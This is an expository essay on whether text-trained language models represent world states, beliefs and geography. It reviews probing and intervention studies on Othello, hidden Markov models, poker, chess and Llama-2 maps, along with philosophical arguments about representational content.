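*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a learner can in principle learn from such examples, using *assertions*. In Python, a programmer can write "x = 3; assert x == 3", and the program stops with an error if the two sides differ. Programmers mostly write assertions they expect to hold, so a large body of code contains evidence about which expressions have the same value.

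Merrill and colleagues give the learner much more than a body of code. It can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context, and the answer is always correct. It must then produce a representation of each expression that lets a second program, without making queries, determine whether two expressions are equal in a given context. They call this *emulation*.

They first prove that emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, a property they call *strong transparency*. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order and checks whether each one equals the given expression. It stops at the first that does and uses that string's place in the order as the expression's representation. In a language of whole numbers and addition, "2+2" and "4" get the same representation, and "5" gets a different one.

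This captures which expressions are equal, but not what they stand for. If every numeral in that language stood for the negative of its usual value, all the same assertions would hold, because −2 plus −2 is −4. Like the four layouts of the Othello board, the two interpretations fit the evidence equally well. (Adding multiplication would rule out the second one, since −2 times −2 is not −4.)

The other theorem concerns expressions whose values depend on context. Each program in the example defines a function that checks whether a written number n is less than M, a fixed and possibly infinite number that the text never gives. The learner must determine when a call to the function is equivalent to "True".

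Suppose a learner asks whether two expressions are equivalent at n = 5, 100 and 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. M might be infinite, or it might be 1,001, in which case the expressions stop being equivalent at n = 1,001. Any finite number of questions leaves such a possibility open, so no learner can emulate every language in this family. Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions in code do not necessarily provide enough information to emulate meaning.

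The proof is sound, but it applies to learning from observation as much as to learning from text. Someone who watched these programs run for n = 5, 100 and 1,000 would see "True" each time and know no more about M than the learner does. M is part of the rules, and no finite set of examples determines it.

The theorem also assumes that the learner must make no errors over an unlimited range of numbers. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has a maximum, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten questions for numbers up to 1,000. They leave a version that tolerates errors to future work. Jin and Rinard note that their experiment doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

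### From games to natural language

Some of this also applies to natural language. A text can be about things that express no thought and look nothing like the text, and the structure of a domain can show up in strings whose tokens are arbitrary. Something computed from words to predict words may therefore still represent what the words are about, so Premise 3 is no safer for stories than for games.

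But the reply to Fodor doesn't extend to real places such as London. Anything with the structure of an Othello position is an Othello position, but a town with London's layout isn't necessarily London. If a model recovered every spatial relation that English texts report about London, we could still ask what makes its representation about London rather than a perfect copy elsewhere. A theory of meaning might explain this by the history of the texts, which came from people who had dealings with London, but no probe can find that history in the activations.

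In natural language, the text also often fails to determine what a speaker means. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, measure this with *entropy*, the average uncertainty about something in bits. Let M be what the speaker means, U the utterance and C the context, including the situation and the earlier conversation. Then

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

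The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains when one has only the utterance. On the right are the uncertainty that remains even in context and the information that only the context supplies. For an Othello record, with the board in place of M and the rules given, the left side is zero. For an utterance it usually isn't, and this limits how often anyone can recover the meaning. If there are k possible meanings and p is the probability of choosing the right one, then

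p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log₂(k − 1),

where h(p), which is never more than one bit, is the uncertainty about whether the choice is right.

Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so a line that means "Do you have chewing gum?" may not contain the word for "you". About a fifth of the lines left out the pronoun. The researchers trained classifiers to recover it from the activations of six models. None of the models reached the theoretical limit of about 93%, and none did much better than the 85% from reading the pronoun where there was one and otherwise guessing "I". Three of the models were also trained on images, but this helped little when the input was only the subtitle.

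A person who read a single line on a slip of paper would face the same limit, because it comes from what is missing from the input. The limit shows that premise 1, which holds for Othello once the rules are given, fails for many ordinary sentences taken alone. It doesn't show that text can't convey what speakers mean, since a model that read the whole script would be less limited.

Yildirim and Paul raise further doubts about extending the Othello result. The network was trained on an enormous number of examples from a small domain, and even the largest collections of text may not cover the physical or social world as densely. Each square also has its own token, whereas few things in the world have their own word that everyone uses consistently.

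In 2023, they asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. GPT-4 had learned both pairs of words from ordinary text, but its answers about the same two objects depended on which pair the question used. By contrast, in the networks that Chawla and colleagues trained on ordinary and scrambled Othello, changing every token made almost no difference to the board the networks represented.

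## States that the input leaves open

The rest of a script often clarifies what a speaker means when a single line of subtitles does not. Other states can't be determined even from the full record, so the first premise of the input-function objection is false for them.

### Two coins

A woman has two coins. The first lands heads with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. She picks one at random, doesn't say which, and flips it three times. The flips come up heads, heads, tails.

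The first coin produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Each coin was equally likely beforehand, so the probability that she has the first coin is now

0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

The probability that the next flip lands heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The *hidden state* is which coin she has. It is not a function of the flips, even given the rules, because either coin can produce the same three flips. The *belief state* consists of the probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states, here 0.8 and 0.2. It is a function of the flips, given the rules. If she repeats the game many times, the belief state will be the same whenever the flips come up heads, heads, tails, but she will have the second coin in about one in five of those games.

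More flips usually make the observer more confident, but never certain. Each heads multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by four, and each tails divides them by four. The sequence heads, heads, tails therefore leads to the same belief as a single heads, so the two histories are predictively equivalent.

In Othello, an ideal observer assigns probability 1 to a single board, so the belief state amounts to the board itself. Shai and colleagues make this point in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), and see it as an explanation of why networks trained on such games contain representations of the board. Experiments on Othello therefore can't distinguish a represented state from a represented belief about the state.

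### A triangle of beliefs

To separate them, Shai and colleagues used *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. One model, Mess3, has three states and three matching letters, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85 or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

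Before seeing any letters, an observer gives each of the three states a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the probabilities become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is B, the process may have moved to the second state, or it may still be in the first and have emitted an unusual letter, so the probabilities become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Seeing an A moves every point into a smaller triangle that extends inward from near the first corner, and B and C do the same from the other two corners. Two letters give nine still smaller triangles, three letters give 27, and so on, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal.

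Shai and colleagues derived this shape from the theory of optimal prediction, then trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. They used linear regression to map its 64 final-layer activations to the three probabilities. The resulting points formed the same fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to a fifth of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone could not have produced the shape.

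However, the result for Mess3 has a simpler explanation. If b is the probability of the first state, the next letter is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659b. The same holds for the other letters and their states, so the next-letter probabilities are the beliefs on a different scale. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that a linear probe therefore can't show whether a network represents beliefs about Mess3 or only next-letter predictions.

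A second process that Shai and colleagues used does separate beliefs about the process's state from predictions of the next bit. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. For an observer who knows where a group starts, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but predicting the third requires remembering the first. In a transformer trained on this process, distances between the representations of beliefs closely matched distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to see this. The last layer alone didn't represent the beliefs well, perhaps because only the next-bit prediction is needed by then.

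*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found this geometry in recurrent networks too. But Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformers use the beliefs.

Balcells and colleagues tested this on six publicly available language models. They prompted them with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed. The language models had to work out each process's rules from the prompt as well as track its hidden state. Toward the end of the sequences, the best linear probes recovered the beliefs about the hidden state with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes were more accurate than any linear calculation from the correct next-letter probabilities could be.

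The researchers then replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions with beliefs from a different sequence. The models' predictions shifted toward those that the new beliefs imply. When the edit was in the last third of the layers, the predictions were about as accurate for the new beliefs as the unedited models' predictions were for the original ones. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. Balcells and colleagues caution that they chose processes the models predict well. They also can't rule out that the edits worked only through the part of each belief that gives the next-letter probabilities.

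### Unseen cards

A poker player's hidden cards are as real as the ones on the table, unlike the abstract hidden states in these experiments. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-based network on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, in which players combine their private cards with shared ones.

A linear probe correctly identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe did so about 98% of the time. The player's own cards and the shared cards determine this rank. The records for the next test included only one player's private cards, and the nonlinear probe predicted *equity*, an estimate of how likely a hand is to win. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

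This is weak evidence that the network has a belief state, although Kamel and colleagues take it as a sign of one. Equity measures one player's prospects, and the study did not test whether a probe could recover the opponents' cards. Two aces are a strong start whatever the opponents hold, so a network could estimate equity fairly well from the visible cards without inferring anything from the betting. The researchers also report no interventions.

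In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three language models play a simplified poker game. Each of the game's three players gets one private card from a deck of 20, and the highest card wins unless its holder folds. Linear probes on the models' activations predicted an opponent's card significantly better than always guessing the most common one. The prompt never included this card, and the only evidence about it came from the model's own card and the betting. That evidence doesn't determine the opponent's card, so even the best possible probe would sometimes be wrong.

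The models were poor at maintaining and using these beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues compared how the decoded beliefs changed during a hand with how they should have changed under the rule applied to the coins above. By the third turn, the correlation had fallen below half its initial value. The researchers also pushed the activations of one model, gpt-oss 20B, toward a stronger opposing card. In only about half of the trials, no better than chance, did its betting move toward how it plays against such a card. Similar edits in a simpler repeated game worked in about 70% of trials. The researchers add that what they call beliefs may not be beliefs in the philosophical sense.

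### A chess player's rating

The moves in a chess game determine the board, but they only provide evidence about the players' *Elo ratings*, which measure their strength. Strong players sometimes blunder, and players with different ratings can make the same moves. Researchers can therefore use a network trained on chess games to compare a state that the input determines with one that it doesn't. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million human games from Lichess, one character at a time. The best network, which received the moves but not the ratings, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

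Linear probes identified the contents of squares with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network. They also told whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3%. Karvonen left out the middle ratings because similar players are hard to tell apart. Probes that predicted the exact rating were off by an average of 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

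To test the board representation, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the activations. With this edit, 92.0% of the network's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 40.5% without the edit. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece.

To get a vector for skill, Karvonen subtracted the network's average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from its average activations in 2,000 games by strong ones. Adding this vector to the network's activations should make it play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The table gives the network's win rate, in percent, against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, with draws counting as half a win.

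| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The random moves made the network play much worse, and adding the skill vector restored much of the lost performance. Karvonen suspected that the network treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and so predicted weak moves. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill, which supports this explanation.

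Later work on another chess network helps explain how changing a skill estimate can improve play so much. Maia-2 predicts human moves from a position and the players' ratings, so it doesn't have to infer either. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) examines positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given low ratings but finds the best move when given high ones. Linear probes for 172 features of the position, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Retraining only the last layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The ratings thus mainly affected how the network used its analysis of the position, rather than the analysis itself. This fits Karvonen's hypothesis that the earlier chess network computes the board and the players' skill in parallel and combines them near the end.

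### The objection restated for beliefs

A defender of the input-function objection can accept all of these results, change the objection's first two premises, and still conclude that the network holds only a function of its input. The flips determine the belief about the coin, even though they don't determine the coin. Likewise, the same chess moves always produce the same skill estimate in the same network. And if a good predictor of Othello must encode the board, a good predictor of coin flips must encode the probability of each coin.

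The defender can go further and argue that the hidden state is unnecessary. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. Kamel and colleagues describe *predictive state representations*, which replace beliefs about hidden states with probabilities of future observations.

Imagine a machine that contains no coins. It keeps track of d, the number of heads it has printed minus the number of tails, and prints heads next with probability

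0.2 + 0.6 × 4ᵈ / (4ᵈ + 1).

After heads, heads, tails, d is 1 and the probability is 0.68, the same as for the coins. The two probabilities are also equal after every other sequence, so no one could tell from any amount of data whether the flips came from the woman or the machine. Training on either would produce the same network. But the machine has no hidden coin, so the defender can say that the network only forecasts symbols and that people add the idea of coins.

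The example shows that a network's contents don't settle what its beliefs are about, as Fodor argued about computers in general. It doesn't show that the beliefs are only about the input. Even a forecast is about a flip that hasn't happened yet, and where there is a real coin, the woman can open her hand and show it. A probability of 0.8 is neither true nor false, but it is closer to the truth if she has the first coin than if she has the second. A description of the three recorded flips would be equally accurate in either case, because the flips are the same.

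An estimate of a hidden state can therefore be wrong in a way that the input doesn't reveal. This doesn't happen in Othello, where anyone who knows the rules can replay the moves and see that a network has given a disc to the wrong player. In Karvonen's randomly opened games, the low-skill estimates are sensible conclusions from the moves, but no weak player made those moves, and one can discover this only by finding out where they came from. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a game in which players secretly choose which piece is royal and can later transfer that status to another piece unobserved. To check whether a language model is right about the royal piece, the researchers have to consult a log that the model never sees.

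An objector may answer that it is too easy for something to count as right or wrong. Someone could count the heads in a sequence of tosses, use the count to guess which coin was tossed, and check the guess. The count would not be a belief about the coin until a person used it that way, so perhaps activations become beliefs about ratings only when a researcher attaches a probe.

This is a fair criticism of probes alone. But Karvonen's network uses its skill estimate to predict moves whether or not anyone probes it, and a wrong estimate makes those predictions worse. In the coin game, a predictor that has seen heads, heads, tails expects heads with probability 0.68, although the real chance is 0.2 if the woman has the second coin. Training penalizes such errors, so it favours networks whose beliefs tend to match the hidden facts behind the data. This argument is weaker for the poker-playing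 models, whose actions often didn't follow from the beliefs the probes found.

Some theories of content require more than this, such as direct contact with the coin or the player. But the fact that the input determines a belief is not a reason to call the belief mere form when its accuracy depends on something the form leaves open, so the restated objection needs a different reason. A jury's verdict may depend entirely on what the jurors heard in court and already knew, and it can still be wrong about who committed the crime.

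## Places and dates: structure fixed by the corpus and not by any one text

In the coin game, the flips were evidence about the coin. The word "Paris" gives almost no evidence that the city lies at 48.9° north, but when researchers give a language model only that word, they can estimate the latitude well from its activations. Most of the information in that estimate must therefore come from the texts the model learned from.

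Let x be the input, T the training text and θ(T) the settings that training on T produces. The network computes activations h from both, and a linear probe W turns them into an estimate:

ŷ = W h(x, θ(T)).

An Othello network also depends on its training, but only for a short set of rules that it applies to a long input. With "Paris", the input only identifies the place, and T supplies nearly all the information about its location.

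Some of this is easy to explain, because an encyclopaedia may print the coordinates of Paris in one sentence. *Corpus-level structure* is structure fixed by a whole body of text but by no single passage in it. For example, an archive might hold letters from people who live along a circular railway with four stations, Ashby, Barton, Corby and Denton, in that order. No letter describes the route, but letters that mention Ashby mention Barton and Denton each three times as often as chance would predict, and Corby only as often as chance would predict. Someone who counted such mentions for all four stations could arrange them in a ring from the counts alone.

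A defender of the input-function objection can respond that the training text still determines the map in such cases, even though the input no longer determines the state. We can expect a model that predicts this text well to encode which names appear together, so a map that follows from this pattern is no surprise. By the third premise, the map is then only form, just as the board was.

The map is a function of the training text, but so is everything else a text-trained network has learned, including its mistakes. Researchers can test whether the map is more than a record of which words occur together.

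### Six maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They collected six lists of names with known coordinates or dates, such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra". The date was the year of death for historical figures and the release or publication date for songs, films, books and headlines. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name and tested the probes on other names.

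They scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| List | Names | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters | Proximity error, 70 billion | Proximity error with group left out, 70 billion |
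|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The *proximity error* of a prediction is the share of names whose predicted positions lie closer to the true position than the prediction itself does. Random guessing gives 0.5.

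Nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones. The probes did about equally well whether the input was a place's bare name or a question about its latitude and longitude, but they did clearly worse when ten random tokens came before the name.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the probes were trained on the true coordinates, so some of the geography may come from the probes rather than the model. If the model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could still give each country a weight equal to its latitude and put every French town in the middle of France, even though the model didn't represent where any country is.

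To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probes, and did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years for the other lists. The last column of the table gives the results. For world places, the error more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to place locations in the missing country correctly relative to others, but not in absolute terms. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They concede that the model might instead have many yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders.

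Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, put texts in chronological order without training a probe. They take a few early texts and a few late ones, use the difference between the two groups' vectors as a time axis, and rank the other texts along it. The resulting order is fairly accurate, even though the researchers supply only examples of the two ends.

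None of this shows that a model uses its map or timeline, though Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence that it uses the timeline. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a neuron whose activity follows release dates. When they fixed the neuron's activity at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous work appeared.

In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that correlating the locations of cities with what people write about them is no substitute for a map, and that the published map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Ernest Davis suggested to him a test in which the model is asked how far one of these cities is from a correctly placed one. If the answer doesn't reflect the misplaced position, the model isn't using the map. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that the answer wouldn't reflect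 it.

The test is a good one, but when a city is placed in the ocean, the error may be in the probe and not the model. Suppose the activations for "Cambridge" don't determine whether the name refers to the English city, at about 0° longitude, or the American one, at 71° west. If both are equally likely, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is about 36° west, in the middle of the Atlantic, even if the model has the right position for each city.

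### Maps from newspapers and novels

Marcus also objected that the finding was not new. In *Language encodes geographical information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured the similarity of the contexts in which newspapers mention the 50 largest US cities. They then applied *multidimensional scaling*, which places more similar items closer together. The resulting positions correlated with the cities' longitudes and latitudes. The method also worked with simple counts of how often the names occur together, and its estimates resembled those of human participants. The scaling uses no coordinates, so it could not have learned the layout from them.

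*Reconstructing Maps from Text* (Avery, Goldstone and Jones, 2020) mentions that researchers have recovered maps from novels too. One study found the layout of Middle-earth in *The Lord of the Rings*. So a text's statistics can reflect a map even if the places don't exist, provided the author kept their locations consistent.

In 2021, it was not clear that language models did better than such methods. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found that the models encoded only limited geographic information, though larger models encoded more. They suggested that models could learn this information from *higher-order co-occurrence*. For example, two towns may never appear in the same text but often appear with the same river. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak results to the models' small size, as the largest had 345 million parameters.

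### How far fixed word vectors go

A *static word embedding* gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a corpus. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), the psychologist Elan Barenholtz used such vectors to measure how much of the map can be recovered from word co-occurrence alone. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, then trained the same kind of probe on the same world places and historical figures.

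Probes on three sets of static vectors reached R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-2. The static vectors thus gave at least half of Llama-2's R² without any network processing the name.

Barenholtz then asked what the extra accuracy consists of, because a high R² can come from very coarse knowledge. For example, one country might have towns at latitudes 0 and 2, and another might have towns at 60 and 62. Someone who knows only which country each town is in can guess 1 for the first pair and 61 for the second. The squared errors add up to 4, and the squared distances from the average latitude, 31, add up to 3,604. R² is therefore 0.999, even though this person doesn't know which town in either country is further north.

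The real data are similar. Guessing that each place lies at its country's average coordinates gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and guessing that each figure died in the average year of death for their century gives 1.00 after rounding. Barenholtz therefore also measured order within groups. He subtracted each country's average coordinates from both the predicted and true coordinates, then calculated the correlation r between the remainders. Guessing from the country alone scores 0 on this measure. He did the same for years of death within each century.

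Averaging the vectors of the words in a name can't distinguish between places called Washington, so he also tried vectors for whole entities. The method he used gives every Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles linked with it. The table compares these vectors with two language models on names that have an article vector. Pairs of numbers are for latitude and longitude.

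| Representation | Places: R² | Within-country r | Median error (km) | Year of death: R² | Within-century r | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| Wikipedia word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
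| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia on places and come close to Llama-2 on year of death. The comparison favors the vectors, because someone has already identified the right place or person for them, whereas a language model has to infer this from the name. Barenholtz claims that successful decoding, even for new names, doesn't distinguish a model of the world from word associations. He does not conclude that language models lack models of the world.

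That claim is well supported, but the table also contains evidence of a real difference between the language models and the static vectors. The entity vectors close about three quarters of the gap between GloVe and Llama-2 for latitude when measured by R², but only 38% of the gap for places when measured by median error. R² gives most weight to the largest errors, so a method can score well on it by avoiding the worst ones. The entity vectors' typical error is roughly the distance from London to Athens, and Llama-2's is roughly the distance from London to Zurich.

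The within-country scores probably also understate what Llama-2 encodes. The probe is trained to minimize squared error, and ordering places correctly within a country reduces that error very little because nearly all the variation is between countries. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has a fair amount of information about where places lie within a country, and the word vectors don't account for most of it. For dates, the within-century correlation stayed at 0.13, so there is no similar sign of order within centuries.

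A harder test is to train the probes on four continents and test them on the fifth. Every probe did worse on the fifth continent than guessing the average would have. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the probes were tested on a long period of history left out of training, Llama-2 scored 0.19, Pythia scored 0.11, and all the static vectors scored below zero.

Barenholtz also looked for the words that account for the geographic information. The vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", those of western places to names of American universities such as "purdue", and those of southern places to words such as "dengue". Together these words indicate roughly where a place is, though none of them gives a coordinate.

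### From distances to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how word company can produce something like a map. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and let PᵢPⱼ be what it would be if they occurred independently. Their score for the pair is

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

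The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they do so three times as often. Earlier work had shown that common methods for making static embeddings choose vectors whose *dot products* approximate these scores. A dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results.

On the circular railway, neighbouring stations have a score of 1 and opposite stations a score of 0. To keep the numbers simple, let each station's score with itself be 2. These vectors then reproduce every score:

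- Ashby: (1, 0, 1)
- Barton: (1, 1, 0)
- Corby: (1, 0, −1)
- Denton: (1, −1, 0)

For Ashby and Barton, the dot product is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and for Ashby and Corby it is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Every station has the same first number. Plotting the other two on a sheet of paper puts Ashby at the top, Barton on the right, Corby at the bottom and Denton on the left, which is a plan of the railway. Turning the sheet or flipping it over changes no dot product, so the counts determine the shape of the ring but not its orientation. The records of Othello games leave the layout of the board undetermined in a similar way.

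This works because the score of two stations depends only on how far apart they are. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, and they prove that evenly spaced words on a ring with this property get vectors made of waves. Apart from a common factor, the vector of a word at position x is

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …),

where x runs from −1 to 1 around the ring. If the score falls off exponentially with distance and there are many words, then

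aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ measures how far the association between words reaches. The values of aₙ shrink as n grows, so the slowest waves are the strongest, and they give the broad layout.

A linear probe can read a position from these waves because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. For a one-dimensional timeline, doubling the number of strongest directions the probe uses eventually halves an upper bound on its squared error. For a two-dimensional map, halving the bound takes four times as many directions.

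This may help explain the failure on missing continents. A sum of waves fitted to be straight over part of the world may not stay straight elsewhere, so the failure doesn't rule out a map-like arrangement, though it counts against a single latitude direction that works the same way everywhere.

The predictions fit the months and years well. How often two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the interval between them, and their vectors form a circle in both static embeddings and Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. Years form an open curve. The researchers had no formula for the 48 contiguous US states, which are not evenly spaced, so they assumed that scores fall off with distance and computed the vectors numerically. The broad patterns they found resemble those in static embeddings and Gemma 2. The evidence for geography is weaker because it rests on a visual comparison.

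The months form a circle even without the scores for pairs of months, which seem to produce it. Karkada and colleagues took the scores for 25,000 words and set the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. The resulting vectors still formed a circle, with the months in the right order.

Their explanation is that many other words also depend on the season. Suppose that "ski" is 1.8 times as common as usual in texts about winter and 0.2 times as common in texts about summer, and that the figures for "December" are 1.5 and 0.5. If winter and summer texts are equally common and the season is all that connects the two words, they occur together

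(1.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.4

times as often as chance predicts. For "beach", with 0.4 in winter and 1.6 in summer, the result with "December" is 0.7. Enough such words can put the months in order without any text that mentions two of them. In the general version, each word has a time of year tᵢ at which it is most common, and the chance of two words occurring together depends only on the difference tᵢ − tⱼ. The time of year is a hidden variable behind the text, much like the woman's coin.

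The vectors for years and months reflect how the corpus uses those words, even where that usage departs from the calendar. In static embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which a great many Wikipedia articles cover. "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb.

### When Poland moves its capital

The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers what follows if a model's states mirror the world in this way. The theory he examines says that representation requires a *structural correspondence*, in which relations among internal states match relations among other things. Such matches are easy to find. For example, distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, which would have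 nothing to do with the frog's behaviour. The theory therefore also requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence, so that its success at some task depends on how good the match is.

Williams uses this requirement to argue that a match between a model's activations and the world may be a side effect. Suppose a model's activations for colour words mirror the relations between real colours. The model may succeed because its activations match the statistics of colour words. If those statistics match the colours, the activations will match the colours too, even though this second match doesn't contribute to the model's success. The same could be true of cities, and the mathematics of Karkada and colleagues shows how.

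To separate the two matches, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while hardly anyone hears about it, so people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody retrains the model. The answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to produce the most likely next word.

He argues that training determines which task a model has. Next-token prediction rewards likely words, whether or not they are true. Many models then receive further training in which people rate their answers for qualities such as honesty, which can give a model the task of answering truthfully. A model trained only to predict text could still use real geography to do so. To imitate somebody who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes.

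An obvious reply is that word statistics have this shape because of where the places are. People write about Warsaw as a capital because it is one, and they mention neighbouring towns together because those towns share roads, rivers and football leagues. The thought experiment changes the fact and leaves the texts the same, but they can't stay the same for long. Had Poland moved its capital a century ago, the texts would be different, and so would any model trained on them. People who hadn't heard about the move would also answer "Warsaw". Their belief would be out of date, but it would still be about Poland's capital and not about how popular the word is.

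This reply shows that the match with the world is no coincidence, but it doesn't show that the model uses the match. A shop's record of umbrella sales follows the weather because rain makes people buy umbrellas, but it is still a record of sales. Whether it also represents rain depends on whether someone uses it to find out about rain. Middle-earth raises a different problem, because the statistics of *The Lord of the Rings* have the shape of a map even though the places don't exist. At most, the reply shows that text statistics reflect whatever the writers were keeping track of, which is often the world.

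### Telling the two readings apart

The model may use a representation of where places are, or it may use only word statistics that happen to reflect the same layout. To decide between these readings, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations once to match the real facts more closely and once to match the word statistics more closely, then comparing how much each change improves the model's performance. This requires cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja", although Canberra and Abuja are the capitals.

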